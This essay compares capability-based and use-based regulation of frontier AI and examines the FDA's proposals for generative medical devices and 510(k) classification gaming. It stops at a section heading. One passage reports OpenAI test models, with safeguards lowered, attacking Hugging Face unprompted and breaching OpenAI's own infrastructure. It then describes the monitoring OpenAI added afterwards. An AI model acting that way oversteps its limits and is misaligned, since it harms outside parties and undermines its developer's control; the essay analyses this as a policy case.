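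Epoch AI, a research group, had counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and added a revenue test. New York's RAISE Act originally had a further test based on the cost of computation, and it covered distilled models, smaller models that learn by imitating a larger one. Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions in favor of California's wording. Illinois uses the same definition but, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists New York's dates and deadlines.

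| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the strictest duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | Same as California |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework; independent audits from 2028 |
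| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | Required |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

None of the state laws defines how much help with a weapon is too much. The laws identify developers by the amount of computation they use, and each developer then describes its own thresholds in its framework. OpenAI, for example, publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law, and the document also serves as the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for. A company could probably comply with the California law while setting quite lax thresholds, as long as it published and followed them.

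Supporters of these laws accept that weakness for now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The EU leaves less to companies, because its code of practice names four risks they must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google's framework covers almost the same four.

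### One model, countless uses

Many products can share one model, so testing it once for a dangerous skill costs much less than asking every business customer to test it, and most customers could not do so. A hospital that buys a note-taking assistant has no reason to check whether the underlying model understands nerve agents, and no staff who could. If the test reveals a problem, usually only the developer can retrain the model.

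A rule aimed at the most capable models can miss a great deal of harm. Raman and colleagues warn that focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities draws attention away from the harm AI already causes, including harm from small, specialized tools. In their first draft, they defined intolerable misuse by capability. After workshops with companies, academics and civil society groups, they widened their scope to include large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

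The Center for Data Innovation replies that other laws should deal with this. Colorado's statute and California's rules on automated decisions both apply to how people use a system, so frontier laws can stay focused on mass casualties and damage in the billions. The reply is convincing where governments have such laws and enforce them. In making it, the Center also concedes that capability cannot be the only trigger for oversight, which few supporters of capability triggers would deny.

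### Misuse ignores the label

A statement of intended use restrains only customers who want to follow it. Developers who run their models on their own servers can do more. Google lists verifying users, monitoring requests and acting against accounts among its possible safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection for models that reached its third safety level. It would control access, scan requests and answers as they happened, examine them more closely afterwards, and quickly repair any weakness found. A scalpel maker has no comparable way to see what its customers do. Because developers can often prevent misuse, whatever the stated use, it makes sense to place a duty on them.

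But attackers and defenders can use the same skill. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief window to do this before attackers catch up. A capability rule that keeps the strongest models off the market also keeps them from the hospital. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced in September 2026 that it was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

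A tier does not have to produce a ban. In 2024, Anthropic proposed relaxing some safeguards for vetted partners, based on their trustworthiness and how beneficial their use would be. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers a trusted-access program, Fairwind. Capability determines which models need such a program, and intended use helps determine who gets access. This arrangement is sensible, but it lets a private company decide which hospitals and banks receive the best defensive tools. It also stops working once a developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

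### Harm before any sale

Unlike a pacemaker on a workbench, an AI model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI explains that it had reduced the models' safeguards so that testers could see their full hacking skills. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Oversight that began only once a product had a stated use would have come too late.

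It is less clear that a capability trigger would have come in time. OpenAI had published its first tiers in December 2023, and they did not prevent the incident. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, its top tier, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been placed in that tier. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. Google's framework has a similar gap. It requires a full assessment before the first external release, and for misuse thresholds it requires deployment safeguards only when a model leaves the company. Its thresholds for AI research are stricter and also cover risky internal uses.

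The natural remedy is to apply the duties at a lower tier and earlier. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had rated that model High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind.

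A use-based law would be harder to correct in the same way. Even if lawmakers treated a hacking test as a use, they would have to decide which tests need strict isolation based on what the model can do, since a student's small model trying the same exercise endangers nobody.

### Harms that nobody can undo

If stroke software misses too many strokes, hospitals can stop using it the same day they find out. Some patients will already have been harmed, but the software won't harm any more. An engineered virus, by contrast, would keep spreading even after its makers were imprisoned. Raman and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to act before such harms occur, with thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety.

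How far to err is difficult to say. Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that thresholds should ideally refer to risk itself. For an event that has never happened, though, the likelihood is largely guesswork. Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion:

expected loss = probability of the attack × cost of the attack

An analyst who puts the probability of a $1 trillion loss at 1 in 1,000 gets an expected loss of $1 billion, while one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 gets $10 million. Neither can prove the other wrong, and they would support very different laws.

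A company that sets a capability threshold avoids the calculation, but Raman and colleagues note that it has still decided, implicitly, how much risk to tolerate. Someone who thinks AI-assisted attacks are very unlikely will regard many of the resulting safeguards as a waste of money, and a capability test will not settle that disagreement.

*Trust but Verify* calls the wider difficulty an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper recommends starting with duties that produce evidence, such as published frameworks and incident reports, and California takes the same approach. These duties impose a fairly small burden if the fears prove exaggerated, and they would help regulators notice if the fears were justified. The argument from irreversible harm therefore supports testing, security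 and disclosure quite strongly. It gives weaker support for stopping a training run or a release, unless tests suggest that a particular model is close to a dangerous threshold. OpenAI was in roughly that position in August 2026, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its defenses.

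## The case for combining the two, or for regulating the developer

Some writers conclude that lawmakers should combine the two approaches, because a rule about intended use does not cover a model that nobody sells yet, and a rule about capability does not cover a weak model that misreads medical scans. Others would set both aside for the most advanced AI and base oversight on which company is building it.

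### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law of the second kind. A company would be a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must be on advanced models that are trained on large and varied data and that the company hopes will handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could pick another amount or count only spending on computation.

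This trigger still depends partly on capability, because the definition of research refers to what the company is trying to build. Without that condition, the law might also cover a carmaker that spent $1 billion on steering and parking software. But a regulator would need to know only the company's aim, not how well it had succeeded.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. With drugs, they approve the product, since a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill already in the pharmacy more dangerous. An AI developer keeps running and changing its models after release, and one badly behaved model can affect others if the company uses it to train new models or to monitor its own security.

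A developer-based law could also deal with several risks that rules about individual models miss:

- A developer might fail to protect a valuable research method, and a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models of its own.
- It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body whose job was to prevent such things.
- It might run hundreds of small models together, each of them below the threshold for a single model.
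- It might have one model that is a skilled agent but knows nothing about dangerous biology, and a weaker model that has the knowledge but not the skill. Each could look acceptable alone, while the two together would not be.

Such a law also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running. The company might also have to report between those dates if it was about to do something that could considerably increase the risk.

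Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would have applied to OpenAI before its models attacked Hugging Face, without anyone having to place those models in a tier first. Whether it would have prevented the attack depends on the duties it imposed, which they deliberately leave open.

### Small developers and split companies

A company could evade a spending test by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. With a research budget of $1.6 billion, for example, it could create four that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to answer that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation. Only five to ten American companies were working at the frontier when they wrote, so a regulator would probably notice the split.

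Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for developers that really are small. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a company could spend far less than $1 billion and still train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A second law with a lower threshold might work if there were only a few such companies. If there were many, governments might consider restricting who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather see heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

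A spending test, like a relative definition of a frontier model, identifies the leaders, so it works best while dangerous capabilities are expensive to build.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also does not cover most medical AI. A company that makes stroke software is unlikely to spend $1 billion on general-purpose models, and the proposal is not meant to cover narrow systems. It is an alternative to capability triggers and is compatible with use-based rules in medicine or lending.

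Lawmakers could also combine the two approaches to frontier AI. A law might cover any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and regulate the whole company, including its security and its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. The revenue tests in the state laws go partway toward this approach.

### Taking the highest of several scores

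*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) combines capability and use in a single scale. Its tiers determine who may access a system. Anyone could download a Tier 1 system, which is for learning. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its more capable systems might require users to register and prove their identity. Only vetted organizations could use a Tier 3 system, and its weights would stay private.

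An assessor would score each system on four axes:

1. **Capability**, judged by training computation, benchmark results and tests for dangerous skills. The last of these should carry the most weight at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
2. **Autonomy**, on a five-level scale. At the bottom, a system only answers direct prompts. At the top, it can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it is deployed.
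3. **Consequences in the field of use**, with a higher tier for fields such as aviation, defense and critical infrastructure.
4. **Usage and safety**, meaning what the developer offers the system for and what evidence there is that it behaves safely.

The system then gets the highest tier it reaches on any axis. A powerful autonomous agent is still in Tier 3 if its developer describes it as an educational tool, and so is a modest model offered for running part of the power grid. A stated purpose can raise the tier but not lower it, so developers lose much of the benefit of describing a system as harmless.

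This rule reduces misses and increases false alarms. Suppose each axis, used alone, would miss 20% of the systems that belong in Tier 3 and wrongly flag 10% of those that do not. If the axes make their mistakes independently:

share missed = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

share wrongly flagged = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 34%

Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems belong in Tier 3. Using one axis alone would miss about two of the 10 and wrongly flag about 99 others. Using the highest rating from four axes would almost certainly catch all 10, but would wrongly flag about 340 others. Requiring all four axes to agree on Tier 3 would wrongly flag almost none, but would miss about six of the 10.

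In practice the axes would often misclassify the same systems, since a more capable model also tends to work better on its own. This overlap would make both effects smaller. If all four axes always misclassified the same systems, using four would give the same result as using one.

Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what a wrongly flagged company has to do. An additional safety test might be reasonable, but Tier 3 also requires closed weights and limits who can use the system. A small program that predicts when an aircraft part will wear out could be placed in Tier 3 because of its field, although it can do nothing else. The EU's AI Act avoids some of this by keeping its triggers separate, so a hiring tool can be high-risk without falling under the duties for systemic-risk models. That looks like a better way to combine the two approaches, because a company wrongly flagged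 under one trigger takes on only that trigger's duties.

Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to oversee the tiers. These bodies would also have to check the developer's evidence, and could temporarily place a system one tier higher if its safeguards proved easy to remove.

### The FDA considers generative AI

The FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, to ask for advice. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA did not address whether existing law would allow the approaches in it.

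Firm rules may be a long way off. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA took a similar path with AI devices in general, publishing a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

The paper is relevant here because a regulator whose whole system depends on intended use is considering tests of broad competence. Stroke software receives a scan and either flags it or does not. No set of test cases can cover everything a generative device might do, because it may receive any question a patient can type and may answer the same question differently the next day.

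The FDA has little experience with such products. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a borderline case, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc converses with the user, but it runs on a fixed protocol.

### The grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is how far the software directs or takes action. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on this second axis. For stroke, they might look like this:

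| Position | What the software does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without pressing for action | Estimates a person's risk of a future stroke |
| Informational, action-directing | Points the user toward a particular action | Tells someone with sudden weakness in one arm to go to an emergency room |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepares an order for a clot-dissolving drug, which a doctor must approve |
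| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts without that supervision | Orders the drug itself |

Risk rises along both axes. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain ranks high, even though both only provide information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

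The grid resembles IMDRF's, with more attention to software that acts by itself. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices that accounts for both the probability and severity of harm. As a device becomes more autonomous, fewer people can catch its mistakes, so a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone.

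A maker could not move its product down the grid just by softening the language or adding "talk to your doctor". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids the word "recommend". The FDA is also considering whether to treat functions for patients as riskier than the same functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

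The grid does not determine whether a product is a medical device. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how positions on the grid correspond to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position would require.

### Ten tests of competence

The FDA's idea for testing these devices comes from how medicine evaluates doctors. Examiners test medical students on a range of knowledge and skills, not on every patient they might meet, and supervisors then watch the new doctors at work.

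The first stage for a device would be benchmarking, which means running it through many standard test cases without patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The descriptions below follow Innolitics' account.

| Group | Element | What testers would check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies | Does it direct urgent cases to care in time, without sending everyone? |
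| Safety | Staying within scope | Does it resist attempts to draw it into other tasks, without refusing proper questions? |
| Safety | Uncertainty | Does it avoid false confidence and defer to a clinician when it should? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines and account for drug interactions? |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on an explanation? |
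| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Does it get doses and units right, and notice implausible values? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can patients understand it, and does it avoid coercive language? |
| Generalizability | Reliability | Does it stay consistent when testers repeat or reword a question? |
| Generalizability | Different groups | Does it work across accents, dialects and levels of literacy? |
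| Agentic skills | Multi-step action | Does it notice when a tool fails, and stop for human approval before an irreversible step? |

The maker would have to set the passing standard before the test. People or an AI model could grade open-ended answers, but the grader would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model.

Testers would evaluate the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, not the underlying model alone. Two companies could build products on the same model and get different test results because their instructions, safeguards and sources of medical information differ. This keeps the FDA's approach tied to intended use, even though several of the tests measure fairly general abilities.

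These tests also have a different purpose from the AI companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. A high score on drug interactions is a reason to let a product onto the market, while a high score on designing nerve agents is a reason to keep a model off it. Of the ten elements, the one closest to a misuse test checks whether the device stays within its scope. A device could pass all ten even if the model inside it was also very good at hacking. If the FDA adopted this approach, capability would affect what evidence a maker must provide, but intended use would still determine whether the FDA had jurisdiction.

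### From old records to live patients

Good benchmark results would not be enough, because real patients leave things out and busy doctors skim. The second stage, clinical confirmation, has five options, in rising order of rigor and exposure to patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** Testers run the device on inputs from real patients whose care is already over.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs alongside normal care and records its outputs, but the staff treating the patient do not see them.
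3. **Standardized patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school examinations.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Qualified clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** Researchers follow patients as the device is used in their care, sometimes in a randomized trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA wants advice on how a maker should choose and justify a method.

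Many questions in medicine have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician. DHInsights, a digital health publication, notes that it is unclear how such a standard would fit with legal liability when a patient is harmed. Even if a device matches a doctor's average skill, it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while doctors tend to make different ones.

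Rare mistakes are especially hard to rule out. If testers see no dangerous errors in a sample of cases, the number of cases they need for 95% confidence is roughly:

cases needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

Showing that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous error takes about 3,000 representative conversations without one. For 1 in 100,000, it takes about 300,000. Somebody has to judge each conversation, and if even one contains a dangerous error, the sample has to be larger. This could be very expensive for a maker that hasn't sold anything yet.

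### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring.

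Innolitics strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can find problems that nobody predicted. The firm is not neutral, since it helps companies take AI devices through FDA review and its author had urged the agency in 2024 to make this trade. The argument is still fairly strong for generative devices, because the version in use a year later may not be the one that passed the test.

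But monitoring works only if someone discovers the mistake. If a device tells a man with chest pain to stay at home and he dies, the maker may never learn that the advice and the death were connected. Clinicians who review a small sample of conversations may not see his, and it would not show that he died. The first patients also bear a risk that a larger study would have reduced. The trade seems safest for functions near the low end of the grid, or where a professional sees every output and can report problems.

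Even a diligent maker may not control when its medical device changes. Many of these devices will run on another company's model, and an update to that model could affect the device. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates, and suggests contracts and technical controls.

It also suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially describe their models. According to Innolitics, the file might cover the sources of training data, known failures in health care and a commitment to give notice of updates. A device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its own product works.

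This is a rather weak step toward regulating the model developer. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A general-purpose developer that makes no medical claims could decline to disclose it, even if dozens of device makers depended on its model. A law that regulates developers could require them to give notice of updates, which the FDA can only invite them to do.

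### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, supports the two axes, but its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a small difference in how someone describes a device could greatly change the burden on its maker. Companies might then design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. For example, if a non-directive tool needed only evidence from old patient records and an action-directing one needed a prospective study, a maker would have a strong reason to make its tool's advice vaguer, whether or not that helped patients.

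The Chamber also wants clear, objective criteria for placing a device on the grid, because two reviewers might otherwise place similar products differently. These two requests are in tension. Clear criteria create lines, and some products will fall just on either side of them, but without lines more depends on the reviewer's judgment. The FDA could reduce the problem by increasing the required evidence in small steps, so that misplacing a device would do less harm to the maker or the patient.

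The Chamber's other main objection is to the word "competency". It fears the term implies a general, humanlike ability, and would rather have the FDA test whether a device performs particular tasks under the conditions of its intended use. Part of this disagreement is about vocabulary. The FDA already plans to choose tests according to intended use, and Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe the checks device makers do today. But the Chamber's approach works best when the maker can list the tasks in advance. For a device that accepts any medical question, some test of wider ability seems unavoidable.

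Lenz raises a problem that comes earlier in the process, which the FDA's paper does not discuss. A device maker normally writes down what its product must do, then derives the passing standard from those requirements. It is not obvious how to write them for a product that gives varying answers and may keep changing.

Groups representing health care providers were more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they think the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for testing before sale. Monitoring after sale is harder to assign to one party, because a hospital may be the first to see that a device works badly for its patients.

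Some of the dispute over the FDA's legal powers predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the agency already had sufficient tools before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology thought the FDA needed to update its routes to market. The Chamber now argues that the grid can help decide what evidence a maker should provide but cannot determine a device's class or route to market, because existing law governs both.

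Lenz expects the proposed pre-sale tests to fit within existing processes, but thinks the monitoring may require new legal authority. The FDA might therefore be able to introduce competency tests well before it could enforce the monitoring meant to justify lighter tests. In earlier guidance, the FDA suggested that data collected after sale could make up for some uncertainty before sale, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

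## How device classification is gamed before a product reaches the market

The Chamber of Commerce warned that companies would design products around the boundaries of the FDA's proposed grid. That warning applies equally to the existing device classes. A manufacturer chooses how to describe its product and which older device to compare it with, and either choice can change how much evidence the FDA asks for.

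Gaming means shaping a product's wording or lineage to get a lighter review. It differs from using a lenient rule that lawmakers or regulators knowingly left in place. For example, class III devices normally need premarket approval, but Congress had let some older types use the 510(k) route until the FDA ruled otherwise, so their makers had no need to disguise anything. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that the FDA reviewed 342 submissions for class III devices through this route between 2003 and 2007 and cleared 228. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FDA should either move these devices to another class or require premarket approval.

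A better rule can fix that kind of problem, but gaming is harder to deal with because the same choice can be honest or not. A company may compare its device with an older one because the two are alike, or because the comparison requires very little proof. Someone who reads the public summary usually can't tell which reason the company had.

Companies have a fairly large incentive to seek 510(k) clearance instead of going through De Novo review. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) found that the median review of an AI device authorized in 2024 took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under De Novo. Some of the extra time is unavoidable because De Novo devices are new in kind, but a company that finds a plausible predicate can still expect to save about seven months and the cost of additional evidence.

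### Predicate creep

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on, back to products sold before 1976. Each comparison can be reasonable even if the last device in the chain is very different from the first. Researchers call this predicate creep.

Suppose each new device keeps 95% of its predicate's design, and the changes fall at random:

share of the original design left after n steps = 0.95^n

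If each new device changes 5% of the previous one's design, about 60% of the original design is left after 10 steps and 36% after 20. Real designs don't divide up so neatly, but in this example no reviewer would have seen a change of more than 5%.

In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the chain of earlier devices behind the FDA's February 2009 clearance of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot whose arms hold the instruments in place of the surgeon's hands. The chain contained 50 distinct devices, including a tissue-freezing system from 1981 and a small surgical sponge.

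Comparing the engineering of 50 devices would have taken a long time, and much of the information is not public, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg looked at product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices with the same intended use and similar technology. A new code along the chain suggests a jump in use or technology. They found 15 codes. Five branches of fairly simple tools, each dominated by one or two codes, converged on the robot. The FDA still described the robot generally as "endoscope and accessories", a category for instruments used to look inside the body, although surgeons operate with it.

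One way to make such a jump is to use split predicates, citing one older device for the intended use and another for the technology. Lefkovich and Rothenberg describe the DePuy ASR XL, a metal hip implant whose maker combined features from three earlier devices. The company sold the implant without clinical testing of the combination and later had to recall it because it shed particles.

The FDA now rejects split predicates, but most of the jumps in the da Vinci tree relied instead on several predicates at once, including intermediate "step" devices that moved the technology toward the robot. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest that a company could seek clearance for a step device it has little interest in selling, just to serve as a predicate for a more ambitious product. That would be gaming, but their evidence doesn't show that Intuitive Surgical, the robot's maker, did this, since a company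 that simply improves its product every year would have much the same record of clearances.

The study didn't test whether the creep harmed anyone, either, and it could not rule out that some codes changed for administrative reasons. It notes that the da Vinci had been on the market for over 15 years without a major recall, though a table in the study lists 24 less serious recalls of the Si model. The study also describes some creep as necessary, because a route that accepted only identical devices would allow no improvements.

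The JET 7, a catheter that doctors used to remove blood clots after a stroke, has a more troubling record. Its maker, Penumbra, brought its first clot-removal system to market in 2007, using as the predicate another company's device that had also come through 510(k). Penumbra's main trial followed 125 patients and had no comparison group. Over the next decade the FDA cleared 12 Penumbra devices on the basis of earlier ones, and only one of the 12 came with new clinical data. Schneider (2021), in *Experts*, takes these figures from a review by Harlan Krumholz of Yale and co-authors. For the JET 7, Penumbra relied on a literature review and existing animal data.

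Penumbra recalled the catheter in December 2020, just over a year after clearance, following more than 200 reports of adverse events, including 14 deaths. A report does not prove that the device was at fault, and stroke patients are often very ill. But doctors and patients report voluntarily, so Krumholz and co-authors think the real number of events was probably higher. They also think that design changes that seemed harmless in laboratory tests caused concern once doctors used the catheter in patients.

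This looks more like lawful use of a lenient rule than gaming. Penumbra's own previous models were the obvious comparison for the JET 7, and the FDA could see how little clinical evidence there was. Patients faced the same risk either way, which is a reason not to give the maker's motives too much weight.

### Predicates with recalls

FDA rules also allow a maker to cite a predicate with a known fault, even if that older device has had a class I recall. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious kind, for products with a high probability of causing injury or death.

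*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined all 156 of the 510(k) devices that had class I recalls from 2017 through 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had cited a predicate with a class I recall of its own. The study also examined 265 later devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates. Devices whose predicates had class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.6 to 11.4, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

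The 44% figure is not typical of all devices, because the study started with devices that had already failed. In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) examined a broader sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, using software to extract the predicates from public documents. Only about 6% of the devices cited a predicate with an ongoing class I or class II recall.

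By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the devices in the sample had had a class I or class II recall. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none. That difference is large but concerns only 0.8% of the sample. Citing more predicates was also associated with more recalls, though the effect was much smaller. Everhart and colleagues describe their study as exploratory.

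Neither study can show that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. Some types of device are complicated and dangerous when they fail, and the maker of a new one will naturally cite an older device of the same type. Matched controls can remove part of this problem, but probably not all. A recall may also result from a manufacturing error unrelated to the design. The findings still support asking a maker to show that its new device does not share the fault behind its predicate's recall, which would be a fairly small burden for an honest maker.

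### The ancestry of AI devices

A regulator learns even less from the lineage of an AI device. The FDA cleared 159 AI devices through 510(k) in 2024, and Almarie and colleagues could identify the main predicate for 155. These 155 devices had 141 different main predicates, of which 50, or about 35%, were not AI products.

A company might, for instance, compare a neural network that measures a heart chamber with older software that has a technician trace the outline by hand. The intended use is the same, and the law permits a difference in technology if the new device is as safe and effective and does not raise different questions of safety. But the older product's record does not show how a neural network fails, for example on images from an unfamiliar scanner, so the new product's own test results matter more than its link to the older product.

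Those results are often missing from the public record. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024, including those that came through De Novo, only 49 had summaries that reported both sensitivity and specificity. Neither figure applies to some products, such as those that sharpen images, and the FDA may have seen data that it did not publish. Even so, outsiders often have no way to check whether a device performs as well as its predicate.

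*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. Sixty accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices as a whole. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for medical specialty, type of company and year of clearance.

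Publicly traded companies had even higher odds, 5.9 times those of other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press them to launch early. Another possibility is that their products have more users, who find more faults.

### Wording the intended use

A company can seek a lower class without changing its product or its predicate by describing a more modest use. For example, it can offer stroke software for sorting scans rather than for diagnosis. This is legitimate if doctors will use the software for sorting, but it is gaming if the maker expects them to use it for diagnosis and writes the intended-use statement to avoid the higher class.

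van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, studied the intended-use statements of 139 AI products on sale in the EU. They checked whether each statement named the medical condition, the part of the body, the patients, the user, the setting and the way the product works. Only seven statements covered all six items, and 78 covered three or fewer. Just 29 specified the patients, although a model trained on adults may well fail on children.

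Fifty-six of the statements included disclaimers, and in 13 cases the researchers judged that the disclaimer contradicted the product's own claim. One chest X-ray tool listed suspected findings and marked their locations, yet was "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device". According to its statement, another product helped users confirm whether lesions were present but did not directly generate "any diagnosis or potential findings".

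A contradictory statement can help a company in several ways. Buyers notice the claim, while a regulator who accepts the disclaimer may assign a lower class. If a patient sues, the company can argue that the doctor was responsible for the decision. The study can't separate these motives, and it did not test whether the 13 products received lighter reviews. Deciding what counted as a contradiction was subjective. The study also relied on statements from vendors, some of whom may have sent shortened versions, and received none for 46 other products.

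A company gains little from softening its claims about a product if the law closes the lowest class to almost all software that helps with a diagnosis. Of the 107 products in the sample with certificates under the EU's older device directive, 52 were in class I, where makers could generally certify their own products. None of the 32 products under the newer regulation was in class I, because that regulation puts most diagnostic software in a higher class. The comparison is imperfect, since the EU gave companies time to move existing products to the new rules.

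### WHOOP and the wellness exclusion

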